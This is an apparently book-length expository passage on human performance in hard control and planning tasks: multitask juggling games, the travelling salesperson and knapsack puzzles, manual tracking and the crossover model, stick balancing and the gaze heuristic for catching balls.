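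In *A Comparison of Human and Near-Optimal Task Management Behavior* (Funk and Shakeri, 2007), ten people played five versions of the game. A computer search for near-optimal play beat them overall, though the best player nearly matched it. At first, people tended to look after many bars badly, but with practice they learned to look after fewer bars well. Funk and Shakeri thought the penalty for an empty bar had initially frightened them into trying to look after too many.

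Falling short of near-optimal play is no great surprise, because finding the best schedule is NP-hard, according to a proof sketch by Shakeri. Neth, Khemlani and colleagues (2006), in *Juggling Multiple Tasks*, therefore compared 12 students with a rule that a person could follow:

1. Rank the bars by how much they count, and then by how fast they fall.
2. Raise the highest-ranked bar to 90%.
3. Raise the next bar, and so on down the list.
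4. Every three seconds, go back to the highest-ranked bar that has dropped below 90%.

This rule keeps two or three bars high and abandons the rest. The students played each of the five versions three times. On their first attempts they did no better than a program that chose a bar at random every ten seconds. They improved quickly and then levelled off, and in the last round they still scored below the simple rule in four of the five versions. The researchers found this puzzling because nothing prevented the students from using the rule. They suggested that the students were unwilling to sacrifice any task, or that the score on the screen didn't help them.

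The same laboratory then tested the second idea. The original game displayed the average score since the start, which players were trying to maximise. In *Feedback Design for the Control of a Dynamic Multitasking System*, Neth, Khemlani and Gray (2008) showed this running average to one group and the system's current quality to another. They judged both groups, 24 students in all, by the running average at the end.

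| Player | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Random program | 231 | 231 |
| Students who saw the running average | 232 | 338 |
| Students who saw the present quality | 340 | 413 |
| Simple rule | 429 | 429 |

Near-optimal play averaged 539, so the simple rule achieves about 80% of that. In the second round, students who saw the present quality did almost as well as the simple rule, and the gap was small enough to be due to chance.

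The running average is a poor guide to how well an operator is playing now. Suppose an operator has averaged 300 for 200 seconds and then finds a better way to play that scores 400. After ten seconds, the running average has risen only to about 305. If the operator had instead averaged 400, let the quality fall to 200 and then raised it to 300, the running average would keep falling despite the improvement. The running average is always up to date, but it acts much like an information delay because the operator can learn very little from it about the latest action. Students who saw the present quality also spent about 16% of their gaze on the score, compared with 9% for the others.

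Much of the original failure therefore came from the display. This fits the fire experiments, where people coped with delays they could see but had trouble with delays they had to infer. However, a similar score doesn't show that the students had discovered the same rule, and the new display helped in a game that, unlike the cold store, has no delayed responses.

### One slider at a time

When a system has several inputs, people can also simplify it by changing only one of them. Xiao and Bramley (2026), in *The Benefits of Staying Local*, studied this with two sliders, A and B, which together set a third quantity, C. Students earned a point each time they brought C into a target band, which moved after every attempt. They had 40 attempts with each of six formulas for C. The sliders' effects added up in some formulas and multiplied in others, and each slider's effect could follow a straight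 line, an exponential curve or a quadratic curve that fell before it rose.

The 32 students whose data the researchers used did better than chance on every formula. Their average score ranged from 23.3 points out of 40, when the effects were linear and added together, to 9.0, when they were quadratic and multiplied together.

Xiao and Bramley also report that every student preferred to move one slider rather than both, but their test for this was very lenient. Only 600 of the 90,601 possible combinations of slider settings, or 0.66%, involved moving exactly one slider. A student counted as preferring one slider if they made such moves significantly more than 0.66% of the time, so about five in 240 attempts would be enough.

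Better evidence comes from fitting models to the students' choices. In the best-fitting model, students usually knew which settings would work and favoured those that required moving fewer sliders. Adding a preference for small movements didn't improve the fit.

A second model that fitted nearly as well assumed much less knowledge. It uses only the last two attempts to calculate how much C changed for each step of the slider, and assumes further steps will have the same effect. Suppose B stays where it is and C equals A²/300. Moving A from 140 to 150 raises C from about 65 to 75, or nearly one point per step. To reach 100, the model moves A to about 176, which gives 103 and falls within the 15 points allowed. To reach 200, it moves A to about 279, which gives 260, or 60 points too high.

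Assuming a straight line is therefore safe for small changes even when the true curve is complicated, and it saves people from learning the whole formula. When the researchers simulated this model, it did well and badly on much the same formulas as the students. But the students' guesses about new settings suggested that they had also learned something about the formulas as a whole.

Changing only one slider also lets the student know which slider caused the result. This works here, unlike in the sugar factory, because C depends only on the sliders' current positions.

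People simplify learning in a similar way when events unfold continuously. In *Less is more* (2025), participants changed quantities and watched what happened to work out which ones affected which others. The best explanation of their behaviour was that they attended mainly to what happened during each change and to the quantities it affected directly. A learner who does this ignores almost half the available information but is about as accurate as one who uses all of it.

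## Experiments on puzzles that are hard for computers

Finding the best schedule in the juggling game is NP-hard, and people did worse at the game than a simple rule did. People seem to have much less trouble with some other NP-hard problems. The best known of these is the travelling salesperson problem, which is to find the shortest round trip that visits every point on a map.

Four points at the corners of a square allow only three tours. One follows the sides of the square. The other two cross in the middle and are 21% longer. For n points, the number of tours is

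(n − 1)!/2

where (n − 1)! means all the whole numbers from 1 to n − 1 multiplied together. The traveller can start anywhere, and then has n − 1 choices for the next point, n − 2 for the one after that, and so on. Halving the result allows for the fact that a tour has the same length in both directions. Five points therefore allow 12 tours, 10 points allow 181,440, and 20 points allow about 61 quadrillion. A program that measured a million tours a second would need about 1,900 years to try all the tours of 20 points.

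Some programs can find the shortest tour of a set of points without trying every possible tour. Researchers who give people maps of up to 50 points have used one such program, Concorde, to find the shortest tours, and measured people's errors against them. Maps of this size are therefore not hard for computers in practice, even though the traveling salesman problem is NP-hard.

### How close people come

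Much of the psychological research followed *Human performance on the traveling salesman problem* (MacGregor and Ormerod, 1996), which tested people on maps of 10 and 20 points. People's tours came close to the best known tours, and much closer than those of three well-known computer heuristics, although Dry and colleagues note that later studies found other simple programs that matched or beat people. On average, people's tours were also shorter than 99.9% of random tours. This result is less informative, because the best 0.1% contains 181 tours on a map of 10 points and about 61 trillion on a map of 20.

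Dry and colleagues asked 40 adults to solve 12 maps each, with 10, 20 and so on up to 120 points. On the large maps, the adults' tours were 11% longer than an estimate of the shortest tour. The estimate came from a program that doesn't guarantee the best answer, so the true excess may be slightly larger.

The earlier evidence that people's time grows in proportion to the number of points came from only six people, three of whom were the researchers themselves. Dry and colleagues confirmed it. The average time in seconds was close to

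6.3 + 1.71·n

or about 23 seconds for 10 points and three and a half minutes for 120. Five other people traced tours that participants had already drawn, which showed how much of the time went on moving the mouse. Deciding where to go took a little over a second per point. The data can't distinguish a straight line from n·ln(n), which curves upwards slightly, but a time growing as n² fits far worse. A second experiment with 70 people gave the same pattern.

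Dry and colleagues concluded that people consider only a small fraction of the possible tours, which must be right. They also argued that the times rule out standard computer methods as models of what people do, but this is less certain. A program that always goes to the nearest unvisited point has to compare the distances to all the remaining points before each move, so its work grows with the square of the number of points. A person may see the nearest point at a glance, because the visual system handles many points in parallel, and so could follow the same rule in linear time. Dry and colleagues acknowledge this when they suggest counting only the steps that come after a person has taken in the layout. Although people spent the same time per point on larger maps, their tours became relatively longer until the maps had about 70 points.

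Whether people solve the travelling salesman problem depends on whether a solution must be the shortest tour or only a short one. In an outdoor game played with a phone, players visit between 4 and 27 real places in any order, without having to return to the start. *Comparison of eleven measures for estimating difficulty of open-loop TSP instances* (Sengupta and Fränti, 2021) reports that only 18% of players found the shortest order. Many went to the nearest remaining target each time. People are good at finding short tours, but on a flat map that is also the formally easy part of the problem.

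### Boundaries, crossings and clusters

A rubber band stretched around all the points on a map would touch only the outermost ones. The shortest tour always visits these in their order around the band, with detours to pick up the points inside. MacGregor and Ormerod thought that people build their tours this way, and in support they found that a map's difficulty depended on the number of interior points, not the total number. In *A model of human performance on the traveling salesperson problem*, MacGregor, Ormerod and Chronicle (2000) turned the idea into a computer model, and its tours covered much the same range as people's on maps of 10 to 100 points.

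Almost all the tours people draw follow the boundary in order. But critics pointed out in 2003 that every tour without crossings does this, because a tour that skips a boundary point has to cross its own path later to get back to it. Perhaps people only try to avoid crossings. This would be sensible, because replacing two crossing lines with two that don't cross always shortens the tour, as it does on the square.

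Only tours with crossings can distinguish between the two explanations. In seven experiments, 117 of 1,826 tours crossed themselves, and 45 of those followed the boundary in order. The critics saw no evidence in this that people tend to follow the boundary. The figure is hard to interpret, though, because nobody worked out how often a fairly short tour with a crossing would follow the boundary by chance. Some participants may also have misunderstood the task. In 16 of the 117 tours, they bent one line around another to keep the two from touching, as if the rules forbade crossings.

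*A Comparison of Heuristic and Human Performance on Open Versions* (MacGregor, Chronicle and Ormerod, 2006) compared three rules with the routes people drew when the route didn't return to the start. The rules were following the boundary, going to the nearest point and avoiding crossings. The boundary rule fitted people's routes best overall.

Avoiding crossings can't be the whole method, because it leaves too many tours to choose from. In *People Efficiently Explore the Solution Space of the Computationally Intractable Traveling Salesman Problem*, Acuña and Parada (2010) let 28 people try each of 28 maps as often as they liked, and told them how long each tour was. For the 21 smaller maps, the researchers listed every tour without crossings that was at most 30% longer than the best. On 20 of the 21, the lengths of people's tours differed from those of tours drawn at random from the list.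 When people revised a tour, they were more likely to keep a link that belonged to the shortest tour than one that didn't. They became worse at this after many attempts, and Acuña and Parada suspected that they were running out of ideas.

A third possibility is that people group the points into clusters, find a path through each cluster, and join the paths. Thirty points allow about 4 × 10³⁰ tours. Someone who divided them into six clusters of five and dealt with each cluster separately would have at most 780 possibilities to consider, because each cluster has only 120 possible orders and there are 60 ways to arrange the clusters in a loop.

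*Use of clustering in human solutions of the traveling salesperson problem* (Marupudi, Harsch and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of this with 67 students and 40 patterns of 10 to 30 dots. The students first circled the groups they saw. After five minutes of arithmetic, they drew tours through the same patterns, half of them flipped. In 52% of cases, the tour entered and left each of the student's own clusters exactly once. The figure was 43% for patterns with evenly spread dots, which implies about 61% for the more clustered ones. UC Irvine's 2025 account cites the 52% as support for a divide-and-conquer strategy.

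Random tours almost never followed the students' clusters, but they are too easy a comparison, because any short tour tends to visit neighbouring points one after another, however the person found it. The shortest possible tours followed the clusters about as well as the students' own tours did, and better on the spread-out patterns. Concorde, the program that computes the shortest tours, doesn't look for the clusters a student would circle, so a match between a student's tour and the clusters is weak evidence of how the student found it.

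The students' timing is somewhat better evidence. After allowing for the distance the mouse had to travel, Marupudi and colleagues found that students took at least 50 milliseconds longer to move to a new cluster than to another point in the same one. But someone who only looked for a good next point might also hesitate before leaving a cluster, since the choice is less obvious when no unvisited point is close by. People may well combine these methods, for instance using clusters to plan the overall route and avoiding crossings as they draw it.

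Dry, Preiss and Wagemans (2012), in *Clustering, Randomness, and Regularity*, found that people drew better tours when the points on a map were highly clustered than when they were random, and did worst when the points were evenly spaced. Sengupta and Fränti describe two studies in which computer programs showed the reverse. In one, two standard programs solved grids and other regular patterns faster than random maps. In the other, a program modelled on ants had more trouble with clustered maps. These studies used different maps and measures, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the instances of a problem that are hardest for people needn't be the hardest for a given program.

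Sengupta and Fränti also propose a way to predict how hard a map will be for people. They draw the shortest network of lines that connects all the points, which is easy to compute, and count the places where it forks. If the network has no forks, it is already the shortest route through all the points. The more forks it has, the more often the traveller has to leave it. This count predicted people's performance at least as well as the best earlier measures, and calculating it doesn't require solving the map first.

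### Changing the distances or the goal

If people find short tours mainly by looking, their eye movements should reflect this ability, and they should do worse when a map no longer shows the true distances.

Cherian, Haefner and Biro (2026), in *The Traveling Eyeball Problem*, showed people between 5 and 25 dots, each of which vanished once they had looked at it for a tenth of a second. Nobody asked them to take a short route, but their eyes followed paths only 3% to 15% longer than the shortest possible, with a larger excess when there were more dots. People also looked at each dot for about the same time regardless of the number of dots, which fits the linear times in the mouse experiments.

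In *Investigating the role of the visual system in solving the traveling salesperson problem*, Sajedinia, Pizlo and Hélie (2019) gave 91 students 30 maps of 50 points. For one group, they changed the distances by colouring half the points red and half blue, and counting each move between colours as twice its length on the screen. Suppose the traveller is at a red point and needs to reach a blue one 10 cm away. Going straight there counts as 20 cm. If another red point lies on the way, 1 cm before the blue one, stopping there reduces the total to 9 + 2 = 11 cm. With these distances, the best tour can also include lines that cross.

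| Map | People's excess over the best tour | Model's excess |
|---|---|---|
| One colour | 12.6% | 14.2% |
| Two colours, no extra cost | 12.7% | 14.2% |
| Two colours, changing colour doubles the distance | 20.7% | 34.5% |

The model in the table divides the map into clusters, finds a tour through their centres, and repeats this within each cluster. It ignores colour, so its 34.5% is roughly what people would have scored if they had planned by eye and ignored the added penalty. People did much better than that, but clearly worse than on an ordinary map. Sajedinia and colleagues concluded that people solve ordinary maps with the visual system and need an additional, less efficient process for the altered ones.

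Individual results varied widely around the average. In *Disentangling perceptual and analytical processes in solving Euclidean and non-metric traveling salesperson problems*, Baradaran, VanDrunen and colleagues (2026) used the same rule about colours and found errors ranging from 3% to 32%. Several people visited all the points of one colour before the other, which requires only two changes of colour, while another person averaged 22 changes per map. The best performers found short tours even on maps with misleading distances, so people can do this without relying on sight alone. It seems that nearly everyone can manage the visual version, while success on the altered one depends on the strategy a person chooses.

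People also do worse when the goal changes. In *Optimizing and “Pessimizing”*, Chronicle, MacGregor and Ormerod (2006) asked people to find the longest tour instead of the shortest. The points and distances stayed the same, but people did significantly worse, and even did worse than a program that always goes to the furthest remaining point. Chronicle and colleagues took this as support for an inherent ability to find short routes. Practice could equally explain it, since people often have reason to take a short route and almost never a long one.

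### Packing a bag

The knapsack puzzle appears to give the opposite result. In *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, Murawski and Bossaerts gave 20 people eight puzzles, with two attempts at each and up to four minutes per attempt. People found the most valuable set of items in 37.4% of the attempts. Success rates for individual puzzles ranged from about 3% to 74%.

To explain these differences, the researchers used a measure called Sahni-k. It starts from a *greedy* rule, which adds items in order of value per unit of weight and skips any that no longer fit. Sahni-k is the smallest number of items that someone has to choose in some other way before the greedy rule completes the best set. Take the earlier example of four items:

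| Item | Weight | Value | Value per unit of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| B | 5 | 2 | 0.4 |
| C | 8 | 6 | 0.75 |
| D | 4 | 9 | 2.25 |

With a weight limit of 10, the greedy rule picks D and A, worth 12 together. No other set is worth more, so Sahni-k is 0. With a limit of 12, the rule picks D and A, skips C because it would exceed the limit, and adds B, for a total value of 14. But C and D weigh exactly 12 and are worth 15. If someone puts C in first, the greedy rule adds D, so Sahni-k is 1 and the puzzle is harder than it was with the smaller limit.

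People found the best set less often when Sahni-k was higher. An earlier experiment with 124 people and the same eight puzzles had found the same relationship. *Not so smart?*, a study of "smart" drugs, found it again in puzzles with Sahni-k values from 0 to 4. People solved 50.3% of those puzzles.

The measure probably works because people's search resembles the procedure behind it. Murawski and Bossaerts found that people tended to start with the items worth most for their weight, then swap items to try to improve the set. They rarely reconsidered items they had put in early, so an unlucky start was hard to correct. Greedy packing also seems easy to understand. In *Unpacking Interpretability*, Pegler, Jäkel and colleagues (2026) showed people pairs of equally good packing plans, and people tended to find the plan closer to a greedy rule easier to follow. Another measure, based on the size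 of the table that a standard exact method must fill in, didn't predict who would succeed. Murawski and Bossaerts had expected this because the table was too big for anyone's working memory.

A computational measure therefore best predicts how hard people find a puzzle when they solve it somewhat as the program does. This weakens the case for a general measure of difficulty, and was one reason Franco and colleagues looked for measures that don't depend on a particular method.

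But the 37.4% makes people look worse at packing than they are. On average, the sets they submitted had 97.4% of the highest possible value. A bag filled at random would have had 85.3%, so people closed about four-fifths of the remaining gap. Measuring by value also largely reverses the order of difficulty, because people came closest to the highest value on the puzzles that the fewest people solved exactly (a correlation of 0.84 across the eight puzzles, although the averages ranged only from 95.8% to 99.0%).

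The contrast with the travelling salesperson problem thus comes mostly from how answers are scored. In both puzzles, people usually get close to the best answer but often miss it. They also can't tell when they have found it. Of those who found the best set on their first attempt, 31% failed to find it on their second.

### Yes-or-no puzzles

Franco and colleagues removed this difference in scoring by giving all their puzzles a yes-or-no answer. Each participant worked on one type.

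| Puzzle | Size | Time allowed | Correct answers | Differences in accuracy explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesperson | 20 points | Up to 40 seconds | 85% | 74% |
| Knapsack | 6 items | 25 seconds | 83% | 47% |
| 3-SAT | 5 variables | Up to 110 seconds | 87% | 17% |

People were least accurate when the gap between the target and the best achievable value was small. The last column shows how much of the variation in accuracy between puzzles of the same type this gap explains.

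Franco and colleagues also used a measure that doesn't require anyone to solve the puzzle first. It counts a puzzle as hard if random puzzles with similar limits are about equally likely to have the answer yes or no. This is the region where Yadav and colleagues found that computers needed the most time for the knapsack puzzle. The odds of a correct answer on hard puzzles were about an eighth of those on easy ones for the travelling salesperson problem, a fifth for 3-SAT and a quarter for the knapsack. A fall to an eighth would turn 95% correct answers into about 70%. People also spent longer on the hard puzzles, by about 5 seconds on the maps and 16 seconds on 3-SAT. (Everyone had exactly 25 seconds for the knapsack, so its times say nothing.)

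This is the best evidence that formal difficulty, measured for single instances, predicts human difficulty. But the result for the maps has a simpler explanation. Suppose someone can judge the length of the shortest tour by eye to within about 10%. They will answer correctly when the target is far above or below that length, and will have to guess when it is close. Any approximate judgement is harder when the two quantities are close, as when people compare two lines of almost equal length. The target's distance from the shortest tour's length could therefore predict accuracy even if people hardly searched through possible tours.

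The simpler explanation is less convincing for 3-SAT, which has no picture to judge by eye. The distance from the best value explained the least there. Even the 17% is uncertain, because every 3-SAT puzzle with the answer yes had a distance of zero, and people found those puzzles harder for some other reason. But the second measure predicted accuracy in 3-SAT, even after the researchers allowed for the number of conditions. So instance difficulty probably matters beyond the effect of near ties, but it is unclear by how much.

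These puzzles are also small enough for a program to check every option in an instant. Six items allow 64 different sets, and five true-or-false variables allow 32 combinations. People's trouble with them can't come from the rapid growth in combinations that makes the problems NP-hard. It more likely comes from having to keep track of several possibilities at once.

### A puzzle that doesn't wait

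Tour and knapsack problems stay fixed while the person thinks, all the relevant information is visible, and no action has a delayed effect. In the knapsack experiment, people spent most of their time searching after they had stopped making progress, which did them no harm. If a fire chief did the same, the fire would spread in the meantime and destroy the forest. People's success at finding good tours is therefore weak evidence about whether they can control a formally hard system that keeps changing.

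For a few years, the physics game Quantum Moves seemed to provide such evidence. The player uses the mouse to drag a laser beam, fetching a simulated atom and bringing it to a target as quickly as possible. The atom appears on the screen as a liquid that sloshes if the beam moves too abruptly. Sørensen and colleagues reported in *Exploring the quantum speed limit with computer games* (*Nature*, 2016) that players had succeeded where computer optimization failed, and that methods based on the players' solutions did better than established algorithms.

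The physicist Dries Sels reexamined the problem in 2018 using one of the simplest alternative programs. It started from a random movement, repeatedly made small changes to it, and found better solutions than any of the players. The comparison in the 2016 paper had shown only that people could beat particular programs. *Nature* retracted the paper in 2020. Sels also found that the fastest way to move the atom depends mostly on ordinary, non-quantum mechanics. This might explain why the players did reasonably well, since most people have years of practice at carrying a full cup without spilling it.

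## Measurements of steering, balancing and catching

Carrying a full cup, steering a car and catching a ball all require corrections within a fraction of a second. Engineers began measuring such corrections during the Second World War, when Arnold Tustin studied how British gunners aimed a power-driven gun. McRuer and Krendel (1974) recount in *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior* that Tustin hoped to describe the gunners with the linear equations engineers already used for automatic machinery. Earlier researchers had thought this hopeless for aircraft because pilots change their methods to suit each machine.

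### Position, speed and acceleration

In the standard tracking experiment, the participant watches a moving line and a fixed line on a screen, and uses a stick to keep the two together. A random-looking signal keeps pushing them apart, so the participant can't learn what comes next. The *order of control* is the number of steps of accumulation between the stick and the line:

| Order | The stick sets | Example | The person mainly has to respond to |
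|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Position | A mouse pointer | The error accumulated so far |
| First | Speed | The heading of a car at moderate speed | The present error |
| Second | Acceleration | The angle of a spacecraft turned by thrusters | How fast the error is changing |

With first-order control, the position is a stock and the stick sets its net inflow, the speed. With second-order control, the speed is also a stock, and the stick sets its net inflow. If someone pushes towards the target until the line reaches it, the line will be moving at full speed and will overshoot, so they have to start braking before it arrives.

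Because this anticipation takes time, people respond later with second-order control. McRuer and Krendel report an effective delay of 0.33 seconds, compared with 0.18 seconds for first-order control, including the time to see the error and move the muscles. People also corrected less strongly with second-order control. For a target that combines swings as fast as one every 2.5 seconds, the model described below gives a typical error of about 32% of the target's movement with first-order control and 56% with second-order control. Actual errors are somewhat larger because these figures leave out the random variation in people's movements.

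Pilots also rate an aircraft lower the more anticipation it requires. To control a third-order system, they have to respond to the acceleration of the error, which they find extremely difficult and can't keep up for long.

A lag in the machine also makes tracking harder. In *Tracking Performance as a Function of Exponential Delay and Learning*, Levine, Senders and colleagues gave 80 people 55 one-minute trials each. The display responded to the stick with a time constant between 0.015 and 3 seconds, depending on the group. People spent less time on target when the lag was longer.

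### The crossover model

McRuer and Krendel's *crossover model* deals with the pilot's adaptability by describing the person and the machine together. With first-order control, a trained operator's stick movements look like a delayed copy of the error. With second-order control, they look like a delayed copy of its rate of change. The combined result is nearly the same in both cases:

dm/dt = ωc · x(t − τ)

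Here m is the position of the thing the person controls, x is the gap between it and the target, and τ is the effective delay. If the target stands still, this is Budd's equation for the shower, with the *crossover frequency*, ωc, as the strength of the correction.

Engineers usually write the model in terms of frequencies:

Yp(jω) · Yc(jω) ≈ ωc · e^(−jωτ) / (jω)

Yp describes how the person turns an error of frequency ω into stick movements, and Yc describes how the machine turns those movements into motion. Dividing by jω, where j is the square root of −1, represents accumulation, and the term e^(−jωτ) represents the delay. Together, the person and machine behave like a single accumulating stock with a delay. They correct errors well if the errors vary much more slowly than the crossover frequency, but hardly at all if they vary much faster. *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*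 (2019) notes that the formula is accurate only for frequencies near the crossover.

Accumulation alone puts the correction a quarter of a cycle behind the error. If the delay adds another quarter, the error has reversed by the time the correction arrives, so the correction makes it worse. The *phase margin* measures how far the controller is from that point:

phase margin = π/2 − ωc · τ

For first-order control, McRuer and Krendel give a crossover frequency of 4.75 radians per second. Multiplying this by the delay of 0.18 seconds gives 0.86 radians, which leaves a margin of 0.72 radians, or 41 degrees. The operators could have reacted 84% more strongly, or 0.15 seconds later, before their swings began to grow. For second-order control, they were more cautious, with a crossover frequency of 3.25 radians per second, but their delay was 0.33 seconds and they were closer to losing control. Their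 margin was 0.50 radians, or 29 degrees, and they could have reacted only 46% more strongly before their swings began to grow.

People adjust the strength of their corrections to suit the task. If an experimenter makes the control stick more sensitive, people move it less, so the crossover frequency stays about the same. If the target starts moving too fast to follow, they correct less strongly, because a late correction to a fast movement can add to the error.

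The crossover model remains a standard reference. *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model* (2020) had an operator control systems of all three orders with a joystick, and used the crossover model to set the target behaviour for its simulated pilot. *An Adaptive Pilot Model with Reaction Time-Delay* (2022) sets the same kind of target. However, McRuer and Krendel measured well-trained, highly motivated people who gave the task their full attention, so their results are of little use for predicting how a tired driver would perform.

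### Balancing something that falls

When a system is unstable, the person also has a minimum speed to meet. Suppose an error x grows by itself at a rate λ, and a person corrects it in proportion to its size τ seconds earlier:

dx/dt = λ · x(t) − k · x(t − τ)

The strength k has to be greater than λ, or the error will outgrow the correction. It also can't be too great, or the person will overcorrect. At the upper limit, the error swings back and forth without growing or shrinking, so it follows the curve x = cos(ωt). Putting this into the equation gives two conditions:

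λ = k · cos(ωτ)

ω = k · sin(ωτ)

Dividing the second by the first gives tan(ωτ) = ω/λ, which is the same as

tan(ωτ)/(ωτ) = 1/(λτ)

For any angle between zero and a quarter of a cycle, the tangent is greater than the angle itself. The left side is therefore greater than 1, and the equation has a solution only if

λ · τ < 1

As λτ approaches 1, the upper limit on k falls until it meets the lower one. With a growth rate of 2.5 per second and a delay of 0.2 seconds, any k between 2.5 and 6.3 works. A delay of 0.3 seconds narrows the range to between 2.5 and 3.8, and at 0.4 seconds no value works.

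In 1966, Jex, McDonnell and Phatak introduced the *critical tracking task*, which uses this limit. A computer gradually raises the growth rate until the participant loses control. Someone who keeps control up to a growth rate of 6 per second by proportional correction must have a delay of less than a sixth of a second. In McRuer and Krendel's data, operators controlling a mildly unstable system had a delay of about 0.13 seconds, so their theoretical limit would be about 7.7 per second, at which an error doubles in 0.09 seconds. People probably fail somewhat earlier, because near the limit even a small variation in the strength or delay of their corrections takes them outside the workable range. Researchers have used the task to measure the effects of alcohol, amphetamine, heat, fatigue and enforced bed rest.

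The limit applies to people who respond only to the error they saw. Someone who also remembered their recent corrections could, in principle, predict the present error and control a faster system. But any mistake in reading the error would grow during the delay, by a factor of 2.7 when λτ is 1 and 7.4 when λτ is 2.

A stick balanced on a hand has similar limits. Near the upright position, its lean grows at a rate inversely proportional to the square root of its length, so a stick a quarter as long falls away from upright at twice the rate. *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (2016) finds that a very heavy stick is no harder to balance than a light one, because the weight cancels out, while shorter sticks and longer delays make the task harder. The paper also calculates that looking at a point low on the stick makes balancing much harder than using a shorter stick and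 looking at the tip, because the low point gives the person less useful information about how the stick is falling.

People correct less smoothly than these equations suggest. In *To react or not to react?* (2014), participants balanced a virtual stick that toppled as if through thick liquid, which kept the physics simple and made reaction delay unimportant. The study found that when people start to correct is partly random. A continuous formula can describe their average behaviour, but it leaves out the pauses between corrections.

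### Catching a ball

The biologist Richard Dawkins wrote that someone catching a high ball "behaves as if he had solved a set of differential equations". *Embodied Heuristics* lists what the catcher would need to know to solve them: the ball's launch angle, speed and mass, the air resistance and the acceleration due to gravity. The catcher would also need to account for wind and spin, which the list omits.

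The *gaze heuristic* avoids all this by using the angle at which the catcher looks up at the ball. Suppose a ball starts at eye height, comes straight towards the catcher and returns to eye height after T seconds. Without air resistance, its height above the eye at time t is

y = (g/2) · t · (T − t)

where g is the acceleration of gravity. If the catcher is already standing in the right place and the ball's horizontal speed is w, the horizontal distance between them is

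z = w · (T − t)

The tangent of the gaze angle is the height divided by the distance, so the factor (T − t) cancels out:

tan(angle) = y/z = g · t/(2 · w)

The tangent therefore rises by the same amount every second. If the catcher is standing in the wrong place, it doesn't. For a ball that flies for 4 seconds at a horizontal speed of 15 metres per second, the tangents are:

| Where the catcher stands | After 1 second | After 2 seconds | After 3 seconds |
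|---|---|---|---|
| In the right place | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| 10 metres too far back | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| 10 metres too far forward | 0.42 | 0.98 | 2.94 |

If the tangent of the ball's elevation angle rises more and more slowly, the ball will land in front of the catcher, who should run forward. If the tangent rises faster and faster, the ball will fly overhead. *Plant Bioinspired Ecological Robotics* attributes this strategy to Chapman.

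A catcher who runs so that the tangent keeps rising steadily will arrive in time. If the tangent equals a·t for some constant a, the distance to the ball is always

z = y/(a · t)

so the distance reaches zero when the height does. This argument doesn't use the shape of the ball's path, so it also holds with wind and air resistance, provided the catcher can run fast enough. Without air resistance, the catcher in the second row would only have to jog forward at a constant 2.5 metres per second. For a ball that is already high, an even simpler version works, which is to run so that the gaze angle stays constant.

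Balls that fly off to one side require another rule. The catcher might keep the ball's direction nearly constant, or run so that the ball seems to move in a straight line. *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* points out that neither the steady-tangent rule nor the straight-line rule requires the catcher to predict where the ball will land.

### Do catchers predict?

*Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball While Running* tested whether fielders watch the ball throughout its flight and found that they did. Some scientists had argued that fielders don't need to, because they can predict the landing place from the first part of the flight. Continuous watching fits the gaze heuristic, but it also fits a fielder who predicts the landing place and keeps revising the prediction.

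Aguado and López-Moliner (2025) tried to separate these explanations in *The predictive outfielder*. A catcher using the steady-tangent rule doesn't need to know the strength of gravity, as long as it is constant, but one who predicts the landing place has to assume a value and will make particular errors if it is wrong. The researchers therefore had people wearing headsets chase virtual balls under gravity that was normal, 10% stronger or 10% weaker. The balls started 40 metres away and landed 3 metres from where the participant had been standing.

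The 11 participants whose data the researchers used ran along different paths when gravity changed. Under stronger gravity, they ran as if they overestimated the time left, which is consistent with still partly expecting Earth's gravity. A model that predicts the landing place and keeps updating the prediction explained 98% of the variation in running speeds, compared with 94% to 96% for a model based on gaze rules. The gaze model also got the pattern of paths wrong, even after the researchers gave it extra freedom to fit the data.

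This is good evidence that people can use knowledge of gravity when they run to a ball, but weaker evidence that they do so in ordinary catching. The ball vanished for the last tenth of its flight, which gave participants a reason to predict its path and kept them from correcting themselves at the end. They also never learned whether they had reached the right place. An earlier experiment by Fink and colleagues supported the steady-tangent rule, but it only compared two gaze rules with each other. At normal gravity, Aguado and López-Moliner's model and the gaze rule predict almost the same paths, so many earlier results fit both.

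A fielder can often judge that a ball is out of reach, and Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017) concluded in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach* that these judgments don't come from the steady-tangent rule. Perhaps people use rough predictions to decide whether and where to run, then use the changing view of the ball to get there. *Computational elements of natural vision* describes an approach that treats catching as optimal control under uncertainty rather than as switching between separate rules.

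### In what sense these tasks are hard

None of these tasks is hard in the computer scientist's sense. A program can trace a ball's path in small steps, and the work grows only in proportion to the number of steps. Prediction is laborious because the catcher first has to identify the system, which means finding out everything that determines the ball's path. The gaze heuristic makes this unnecessary. Aguado and López-Moliner's predictive model also requires much less information than Dawkins's calculation. It uses what the eye sees, the size of the ball and the strength of gravity.

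The control theorist's measure is more useful here, and it predicts human difficulty as long as the formal problem includes the person's own delay. If the delay is left out, the unstable system is about as easy to control as a shower, because any correction stronger than the growth rate will stabilize it. Including the delay makes some systems impossible to control for anyone who corrects in proportion to the error. The prediction depends only on the growth rate and the delay, both of which experimenters can measure.

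### When skilled pilots overcorrect

*Pilot-induced oscillation* occurs when a pilot's own corrections keep an aircraft swinging. In *Striving for safety*, Flach, Carroll and colleagues (2015) attribute it to reacting too strongly. Suppose a pilot has the second-order figures above, a strength (crossover frequency) of 3.25 and a delay of 0.33 seconds, and a fault in the control system adds another 0.2 seconds. The product of strength and delay rises from 1.07 to 1.72, above the limit of 1.57, so the swings grow. At the limit, one full swing takes four times the delay, or about two seconds.

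People naturally correct a growing error harder, which makes these swings worse. To restore the original margin, the pilot would have to react about 38% less strongly. If the aircraft is stable by itself, holding the stick still would also end the oscillation. Either may be hard to do close to the runway, and after years of practice with the normal delay, the pilot is used to reacting more strongly than the new delay allows.

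### Why slow systems may be different

As with the shower, weaker corrections can offset a longer delay. A manager whose corrections take three weeks to arrive can avoid growing swings by correcting less than about half the gap each week. Flach and colleagues similarly recommend small, tentative actions when results take a long time to appear.

The manager has far fewer chances to discover this. An operator with a crossover frequency of 4.75 radians per second could complete about 45 cycles of error and correction in a one-minute trial, far more than in a whole beer game. The operator also sees the error continuously, and a catcher sees the ball. Someone running a slow system may not see the result of a correction until other events have also changed the system.

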